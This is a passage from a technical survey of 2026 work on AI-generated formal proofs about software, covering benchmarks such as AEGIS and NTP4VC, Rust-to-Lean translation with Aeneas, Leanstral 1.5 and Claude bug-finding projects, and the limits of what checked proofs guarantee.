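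Only the NTP4VC result separates proofs (588) from refutations (nine). The source programs had all passed their own verifiers, so a false obligation probably comes from an error in generation or translation, which Xu and colleagues had warned might happen. Because nine obligations were refuted, a prover that never attempts refutations could score at most 591 out of 600. EasyProver proved 98.0% of the obligations, while the best specialised prover in the January test of NTP4VC reached 3% without feedback from Lean.

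The paper lists these scores as single attempts, but one EasyProver attempt can involve hundreds of agents. Its only data on time and cost are plots of the resolved NTP4VC tasks, which leave out the three failures. The text gives no total or average in minutes or dollars, and the paper has no cost figures for VERINA, AlgoVeri or CLEVER. Yao and colleagues criticise the pursuit of pass rates regardless of budget. They argue that most obligations in real software are routine and only a few need deep reasoning, so a prover should be judged on how many it can prove for a given sum. Their own system, CoCo-Prover, proved NTP4VC obligations for roughly two dollars or less each, and with GPT-5.6 Terra it cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest rival system they tested. Without such figures for EasyProver, readers cannot tell how much its last few points on NTP4VC cost.

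Some of the success could also come from memorised solutions. Fable 5's training cutoff is not public, and Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen solutions to the competition problems they used. The same concern applies to VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, which were public well before October 2026. A remembered proof is still valid, but it is poor evidence of how the system would do on new code.

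### From Rust to Lean

AEGIS partly addresses this problem, since its theorems did not exist before the researchers generated them. The theorems are also about ordinary Rust programs that a tool called Aeneas has translated into Lean, whereas VERINA's programs were written in Lean.

The translation relies on Rust's ownership rules. While one part of a Rust program holds permission to change a piece of data, no other part can read or change it, so a function that changes an array in place can be modelled as one that returns a new array. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes the two steps. A tool called Charon extracts the program from an intermediate form that the Rust compiler produces, and Aeneas turns the result into Lean functions with no pointers or memory. The proof is in a separate Lean file and the Rust source stays unchanged,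 whereas Verus annotations are written inside the Rust code.

A translated program is harder to reason about than one written for Lean, for several reasons:

- **Failure.** Adding two 64-bit integers can overflow, and reading an array can go out of bounds. In the translation, each such operation returns either a value or an error. A specification states that the whole call finishes without an error and that its result meets the postcondition. Even if the postcondition is simply "true", the proof has to show that the program never crashes and always stops.
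- **Machine integers.** As in Verus, the proof has to move between mathematical integers and the program's fixed-width ones, and show that every value fits.
- **Loops.** Aeneas turns each loop into one function that performs a single pass and another that repeats it. The proof needs an invariant and a quantity that shrinks on every pass, and a nested loop needs its own.
- **Writes.** An assignment to one element becomes a function that rebuilds the array. The proof has to show after each write that the length is unchanged, or later reads may be out of bounds.

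### How AEGIS makes its tasks

An AI agent first writes Rust solutions to LeetCode problems. Ganguly and colleagues keep only problems that a single function can solve using simple data such as integers, lists, strings and trees. They exclude programs that need hash tables, closures or some kinds of shared reference because the pipeline can't handle them.

Each solution must pass the problem's tests in Rust. The researchers then run the Lean translation on the same inputs and require the same outputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 (86.8%) passed every stage. Matching outputs are good evidence that a translation is faithful, but only on the inputs tested. The proofs are about the Lean version, so if an error in Aeneas went undetected by the tests, a proof would still be valid, but for a program slightly different from the Rust solution.

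A second agent reads the problem, the Lean program and some examples, and writes theorems about the program. Some state exactly what the result should be, while others state only that the program finishes, that the output has the right length, that a particular edge case works, or that two runs on related inputs give related answers. The researchers also request some false statements, for instance with a missing precondition, so that the benchmark includes refutations. After they removed duplicates and trivial claims, 11,533 statements remained. A different agent writes each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover can't choose an easier one.

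### A 19-line program and its 412-line proof

One of the paper's worked examples is a LeetCode problem where the task is to find the XOR of every subset of a list and add the results. The XOR of two numbers has a 1 in each binary position where exactly one of them has a 1. For the list 5, 1, 6, the eight subsets have XORs 0, 5, 1, 6, 4, 3, 7 and 2, which add up to 28.

The Rust program doesn't list the subsets. For a list A of n numbers, it uses the identity

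sum of xor(S) over all subsets S = or(A) × 2ⁿ⁻¹

where or(A) has every binary digit that is set in at least one number of the list. In the example, or(A) is 7 and the answer is 7 × 4 = 28. To see why this holds, take a digit that is set in some number x, and pair each subset that lacks x with the same subset plus x. Exactly one of the two XORs has the digit set, so the digit appears in half of the 2ⁿ subsets.

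The program computes or(A) in one loop and 2ⁿ⁻¹ in another, by repeated doubling, then multiplies the two. Its 19 lines become 83 in Lean. The theorem states that if the list has between 1 and 12 numbers, each from 1 to 20, the call succeeds and returns the sum of the XORs.

These limits look like a detail of the LeetCode problem, but the theorem would be false without a limit on the length. With 64 numbers in the list, the doubling loop would have to reach 2⁶³, which is one more than the largest signed 64-bit integer, and the program would fail. Under the stated limits, or(A) is at most 31 and the doubling stops by 2¹¹, so the product is at most

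31 × 2,048 = 63,488

EasyProver's proof first establishes the identity for ordinary natural numbers, by induction on the list. Adding a number c to the list doubles the subsets, because each old subset now also appears with c in it. The XORs of these new subsets start from c instead of 0, and the identity as stated has no such starting value. EasyProver therefore proved a more general one, in which every XOR starts from some number a below 32:

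sum of (a ⊕ xor(S)) over all S + (a & or(A)) × 2ⁿ = a × 2ⁿ + or(A) × 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here ⊕ is XOR, and a & b keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. Setting a = 0 gives the original identity. The induction step depends on a fact about three numbers, which the proof establishes by having Lean check all 32³ = 32,768 combinations. This is possible because each number is below 32.

The rest of the file connects the identity to the program. One invariant is that after i passes the running total is the OR of the first i numbers and is below 32. Another is that after k doublings the factor is 2ᵏ. Further lemmas show that XOR and OR give the same results on 64-bit machine integers as on natural numbers when the values are small. The finished file has 412 lines.

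This proportion is typical of the paper's six solved examples, where programs of 19 to 67 lines needed proof files of 289 to 1,167 lines. In another example, each pass over a list of digits replaces each pair of neighbouring digits with the last digit of their sum, until one digit is left. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 3, 5, 7, 9, then 8, 2, 6, then 0, 8, and finally 8. The theorem states that reversing the list doesn't change the answer. The agent that wrote the theorem explained this through the symmetry of binomial coefficients. EasyProver found a simpler argument, which is that a pass over the reversed list gives the reverse of the original pass because a + b = b + a. The theorem and its proof take up the last 25 lines of a 431-line file, and most of the other lines prove that the Rust loops carry out these passes.

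### Half of the statements in 30 minutes

Ganguly and colleagues tested EasyProver on a sample of 2,000 statements about 1,257 programs, balanced by difficulty and type. They left out statements written to be false and any that an automatic search for counterexamples had already refuted. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver attempted 1,997 and proved 1,054, or 52.7% of the sample. The median proof file has 104 lines.

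| Group of statements | Proved |
|---|---|
| Edge cases | 84.1% |
| Explicit contracts | 31.0% |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 66.7% |
| Hard LeetCode problems | 37.6% |

Explicit contracts, such as the one for the XOR program, come closest to stating that a program is correct, and EasyProver proved fewer than a third of them. Some of the other theorems are very weak. One, about a program that sorts a list into an order given by a second list, states only that the program finishes without an error, so a program that returned an empty list would also satisfy it. The overall 52.7% is therefore not the share of programs that EasyProver proved correct.

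An unsolved merge sort example shows that even these modest claims can be hard to prove. The theorem states that the program finishes successfully on any list of 1 to 50,000 numbers, and doesn't require the output to be sorted. The 66-line Rust program becomes 328 lines of Lean with eight loops. The program merges neighbouring sorted runs of length 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. To find where a run ends, it computes left + 2 × width and then caps the result at the length of the list, so the proof has to show that the uncapped sum fits in a machine integer. The proof also has to track two reading positions and a writing position through three merging loops, each continuing from where the previous one stopped. Proving that the outer loop stops takes more work than usual because the width doubles each time instead of going up by one.

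The merge sort theorem is almost certainly true, because the width is less than 50,000 whenever the program computes that sum, which keeps the sum below 150,000. EasyProver ran out of time before proving it. For most of the other 942 unresolved statements, nobody knows whether they are true. EasyProver attempted 1,997 statements, proved 1,054, refuted none and left 943 unresolved. The screening had removed the false statements that were easy to detect, and any that remained may have been false only on unusual inputs. If many of the 943 are false, EasyProver's success rate on true statements is higher than 52.7%.

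Ganguly and colleagues don't state a time limit for the older benchmarks in the text, so a tighter limit may explain part of the fall from nearly 100%. They ran the sample only once, with one limit, so their results don't show how many more statements a longer run would have proved.

### Comparisons nobody has run

The paper's results come from a very strong model running in an elaborate harness, and it doesn't measure how much each contributes. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean as an ordinary tool, or remove parts of the harness one at a time, because each variant would have needed a full run over the benchmarks.

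Other studies suggest that the model would do well without the harness, at least on the older benchmarks. In Lwin's test on VeriSoftBench, Fable 5 did better in plain Claude Code than in the more elaborate Numina-Lean-Agent. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude Code with the older Opus 4.6 could prove programs correct for most of CLEVER's sound problems. However, CoCo-Prover beat every model's own coding agent on NTP4VC under equal caps on time and cost, though the gain was smallest for the model that did best on its own. For a model as strong as Fable 5, the harness may therefore add little on short tasks and more on long proofs that would fill a single agent's context. AEGIS would be a good test of this, since there is still plenty of room for a better score.

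EasyProver also has no reported results on a large software project. NTP4VC takes its obligations from real C code, but each one is a separate theorem with its definitions supplied. Ganguly and colleagues didn't try Vero or VeriSoftBench, where a proof has to build on a project's own lemmas. Yao and colleagues ran CoCo-Prover on Vero's proof tasks, where its best result was 60.5%, far below its scores on single functions.

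No one has run a specialised prover on AEGIS. EasyProver's results are strong evidence that a general model needs no extra training to beat the specialised provers' published scores, but they don't show how a specialised prover would perform with the same tools. Goedel-Code-Prover could be run on AEGIS without much change, because AEGIS sets the same kind of task as VERINA and the prover's search already has a limit of 30 minutes per run. However, it was trained on programs written directly in Lean, so Aeneas's error values and rebuilt arrays would be new to it.

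Ganguly and colleagues also propose AEGIS as a training environment, though they haven't trained a model on it. Lean's verdict would supply the reward, and the pipeline can generate more tasks without human experts, which would help with the shortage of examples that has held back small provers. But a statement the model can neither prove nor refute gives no reward. A small model would probably fail on most explicit contracts at first and learn nothing from them. Ma and colleagues met this problem in Dafny and solved it by giving credit for partial proofs. The edge-case statements, most of which EasyProver could prove, would be an easier place to start.

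## Proofs about software in use: Leanstral 1.5 and Claude

The programs in AEGIS are solutions to LeetCode problems, but in 2026 several groups tried proofs on software that people use. Mistral, a French AI company, used Leanstral 1.5, a model specialised for Lean, to look for bugs in 57 Rust repositories. Anthropic used Claude, its general model, to prove that test programs for 123 open-source libraries cannot crash.

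Software in use seldom comes with a formal specification, so each group first had to decide what to prove. Mistral had its model infer the developers' intentions from the code, while Anthropic reused tests that developers had already written.

### Leanstral 1.5 on 57 repositories

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a free model with 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are used per token. The model counts as small by the number of parameters used per token, but a machine running it must still hold all 119 billion in memory.

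Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 mainly on mathematics, but partly as an agent. In one training environment, the model had to prove or disprove a theorem and could revise its answer after each compiler error. In the other, it edited files, ran commands and inspected Lean's open goals. Most of the specialised provers in the earlier comparisons wrote whole proofs without feedback, so Leanstral 1.5 is a better test of what specialised training can do. Its results depend heavily on the token limit. With eight attempts per problem on PutnamBench, it solved 244 of the 672 problems at 200,000 tokens per attempt, and 587 at 4 million.

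The search for bugs had four steps:

1. Aeneas, the translator behind AEGIS, turned the Rust code into Lean.
2. Leanstral read the code, inferred what its developers intended, and stated properties that the code should have.
3. It made up to four attempts to prove each property.
4. If all four failed, it made up to four attempts to prove the negation.

Leanstral found 47 properties that the code violated. Eleven of these pointed to real bugs, including five that nobody had reported on GitHub. The other 36 were false alarms, probably because Leanstral misjudged what the code was meant to do, for example by requiring a property to hold for inputs that the program never receives. A Leanstral model also came last at choosing and stating theorems in the VeriBench test. Still, a developer would read only about four reports for each real bug. Mistral does not report how many properties Leanstral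 proved or left undecided, so we cannot tell from this run how many bugs it missed.

### The varinteger overflow

One of the bugs was in varinteger, a Rust library that stores small integers in fewer bytes than large ones. Negative numbers need special treatment, because a computer's usual representation of −1 looks like a huge positive number. Zigzag coding solves this by alternating between the two signs:

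0 → 0, −1 → 1, 1 → 2, −2 → 3, 2 → 4

An even code n decodes to n/2 and an odd code to −(n + 1)/2. The largest 64-bit code, 2⁶⁴ − 1, is odd and should decode to −2⁶³, the smallest signed 64-bit integer. The library's function first computes n + 1, which does not fit in 64 bits. In a debug build of the Rust code the program crashes, while in a release build the sum wraps round to 0 and the function returns 0 instead of −2⁶³. The equivalent formula −(n/2) − 1, with the division rounded down, avoids the overflow.

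Aeneas's translation treats an overflow as an error, so a theorem stating that the function succeeds on every input is false, and the largest code is a counterexample. Someone who distrusts the translation can still check the counterexample by running the Rust program on it.

Mistral argues that testing and fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) would typically miss this bug. This is clearly right for purely random tests. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a thousand random tests miss a bug affecting one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time. This bug affects one input in 2⁶⁴, so even billions of random tests would almost certainly miss it. But careful testers and many fuzzers deliberately try the largest value. The example shows that the pipeline can find a bug that a library's own tests missed,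 but it doesn't show that finding the bug required a proof.

### A proof about running time

Leanstral also proved a bound on running time, which most of the specifications in the earlier benchmarks leave out. An AVL tree is a binary search tree that rebalances itself after each insertion or deletion, so that its height grows only with the logarithm of the number of elements. Leanstral proved that both operations take O(log n) steps in an existing implementation. For insertion into a tree of height h, it first established that

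steps ≤ 48h + c

for a constant c, and then linked h to the number of elements. An AVL tree with a million elements has at most 28 levels, so an insertion takes at most 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps plus the constant.

The implementation's step counter is embedded in its control flow, so the proof had to cover every way the tree can rebalance. Leanstral used 2.7 million tokens and had to compress its context 22 times. This is good evidence that a small model can sustain a long proof, though Mistral does not report how often such attempts fail.

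### The price comparison with Claude

Mistral's cost comparison with Claude uses FLTEval, a benchmark whose tasks come from pull requests to a project that is proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. FLTEval therefore tests mathematical proof engineering, such as adding lemmas to a large existing library, rather than proofs about software.

Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 on FLTEval with one attempt per task and 43.2 with eight, against 39.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mistral puts Leanstral's cost at one seventh of Opus's, but doesn't say how many attempts Opus had. If it had one, Opus did much better on a single attempt, and Leanstral scored higher because its attempts were cheap enough to repeat. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model by July. The result is decent evidence that Leanstral offers cheap proofs in a mathematical project, but it is little evidence of which model is more capable and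 doesn't measure the cost of verifying a program.

FLTEval's source material has also been overtaken. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic had announced a complete, 13-million-line Lean formalisation of the theorem by September.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's project was much larger. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal methods company, on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 123 libraries.

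A fuzz test is a short program that passes an input to a library and reports a failure if the library crashes, misuses memory or violates an assertion. The fuzzer runs it on as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic's theorems replace "as many as time allows" with "all":

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program run on x exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 test programs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The developers had already decided what each test should exercise, so Claude could not pick an easier theorem, whereas Leanstral could in principle. Most of the guarantee is only that nothing crashes, but if a test also asserts that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, the theorem covers that too.

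The proofs concern compiled machine code instead of the source, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them, but they are long. OpenNET's Russian-language account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The whole project took a few weeks, whereas the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years. However, seL4's theorem is far stronger because it states exactly what the kernel does.

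Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One, a buffer overflow in the widely used XML parser libexpat, is now identified as CVE-2026-56132. A library that can crash cannot be proved crash-free, so for the libraries with such bugs, the proof applies to the patched version. Users benefit only when the maintainers adopt the patch. Anthropic also published specifications for some programs that Claude could not prove safe.

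Two smaller experiments tested whether software behaves correctly, not only whether it crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Anthropic then compared this interpreter with the standard one, CPython, on more than 1.7 million generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases. The comparison was necessary because the proof can't show that the formal description matches Python as people use it.

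### Limits of the no-crash proofs

The theorems assume a simplified computer that runs a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory, and loads a program with all its library code built in. They therefore do not cover bugs that involve several threads, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. They also cover only the parts of each library that the 239 tests reach.

The machine code is for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops, servers or phones use. Compiling the same library for another processor produces a different program, which the proof doesn't cover. Two projects released soon afterwards worked on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an entire Linux program for x86, the design in most PCs and servers. Frontier models produced the proof with human experts. Leip calls x86 notably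 harder to model than RISC-V.

The other project, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, deals with libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, on 64-bit ARM processors. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of authentication and forward secrecy, which are much stronger properties than the absence of crashes. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and autonomous agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. To trust the result, a reader has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

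No-crash proofs also do not rule out logic bugs, where software runs normally but breaks a rule its developers had in mind. For example, an access check might let the wrong person in. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools rarely detect logic bugs because these bugs seldom cause a crash.

### Aleph and Aristotle on cryptographic code

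*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) is the only study here that used two specialised services on the same project. Runtime Verification, the company behind the paper, applied Aristotle and Aleph to parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero. These are Rust projects for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a computation was done correctly without repeating it. The paper gives no separate results for Aristotle, so it does not show which service did better. Its only itemised AI results are two theorems that Aleph proved in February 2026.

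Both concern a short Plonky3 function that decides how far to shrink a problem in one round. If the problem has size 2ᵃ now, must end at size 2ᵇ, and has to stop at size 2ᶜ on the way, the function returns the smallest of a − b, a − c and a fixed cap m. With a = 10, b = 3, c = 8 and m = 4, these are 7, 2 and 4, so it returns 2. If there is no stop on the way, it returns 4. The theorems state that a returned result r satisfies

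r ≤ m and r ≤ a − b

Aleph split each theorem into small lemmas, such as one stating that the smaller of two numbers is at most the second. It also found that the first bound holds without the assumption a > b. The second bound needs it, because otherwise the subtraction would go below zero.

Both theorems are modest because they assume that the function returned a result, so a function that always crashed would satisfy them. The second also covers only the case with no stop on the way. The other four theorems about the function were still unproved, although the paper's summary table lists all six as proved.

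Klaus and colleagues found the provers reliable on control flow, simple arithmetic and the routine steps that the translation adds. People still had to find loop invariants, work out harder algebraic identities and decide what to assume about outside code. The study's data set is tiny, and by October EasyProver was finding its own invariants for loops that Aeneas had translated.

### No common tasks

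These projects share no tasks, so they don't rank the systems.

| System | Software | What the theorems claim | Who chose the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | 57 Rust repositories, translated into Lean | properties inferred from the code | the model |
| Claude | 239 test programs for 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V | no crash on inputs below 64 MB | developers, through their tests |
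| Aleph | one Plonky3 function, translated into Lean | bounds on the result | engineers |
| AlphaProof Code | libsignal, compiled for ARM | security of the Signal protocol | a human-guided agent |

Claude's hundreds of bugs and Leanstral's 11 come from searches too different to show which model is better. Safe Rust already prevents most of the memory errors that fuzz tests look for, so Leanstral was searching code where such bugs are rare. It also had at most eight attempts per property, while Anthropic's project ran for weeks. A fair comparison would run both models through Mistral's pipeline on the same repositories with the same budget.

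### What a checked proof leaves open

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalised the code of a software kit for building agents, and that a couple of short prompts had led to 16 bug fixes. Some readers took this to mean that verification was now easy, while others objected that nobody knew what the proofs were about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two of the Runtime Verification researchers, call the objection half right in *The proof is in the spec*. A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions, but not that the definitions match the program or that the theorem expresses what people wanted.

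In their example of the first problem, Claude was asked for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and especially of how its servers agree with each other. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same set of tests, models scored near 100% on the syntax of their specifications and about 46% on matching the real system.

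Mechanical translation, as with Aeneas, is much safer because fixing an error in a translation rule fixes it for every program, but it doesn't remove the problem. When Aeneas could not handle one of Plonky3's functions, Klaus and colleagues rewrote the function's mathematical core by hand and verified the rewrite. The proofs then depend on their judgement that the two versions agree. Running both on the same generated inputs would catch many differences, and Ganguly and colleagues check AEGIS's translations this way.

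Tolmach and Klaus illustrate the second problem with a short algebra example. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave a specialised formalising model the false claim that the answer is 51, and the model wrote a Lean statement in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false claim becomes provable.

Bugs can also lie in the software that a verified program depends on. A post on kirancodes.me describes a Claude agent that fuzzed a compression library written in Lean. The library's main theorem states that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the explanation that both lay outside what the proofs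 cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits, a security company, found that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 would display a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Such errors are rare, and checking proofs with comparator's additional kernels reduces the risk further.

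The usual reply to the objection is that formalising code finds real bugs, regardless of the proof's value. A bug report doesn't depend on the model being faithful, because a developer can run the failing input on the real program. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) is the largest example. Andrews and Zhang had Opus 5.5 copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the interpreter, and the proofs had led to 418 bug reports. Most are small, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang attribute the bug discoveries to the proof checker, which forces a proof to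 deal with every odd case.

That shows that formalising finds bugs, but not that it finds more than the same model would by reading the code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers some evidence on this. The company has been verifying the riskiest parts of the Monad blockchain since early 2025, and the work exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Category Labs chose these examples, and a fair test would also count the bugs that the model found and the proofs did not. Anthropic's December study compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best, which suggests some caution. For someone who only wants to find bugs, a proof may take more work than necessary. But when the search finds no bugs, a proof also rules out every bug of the kind the theorem describes.
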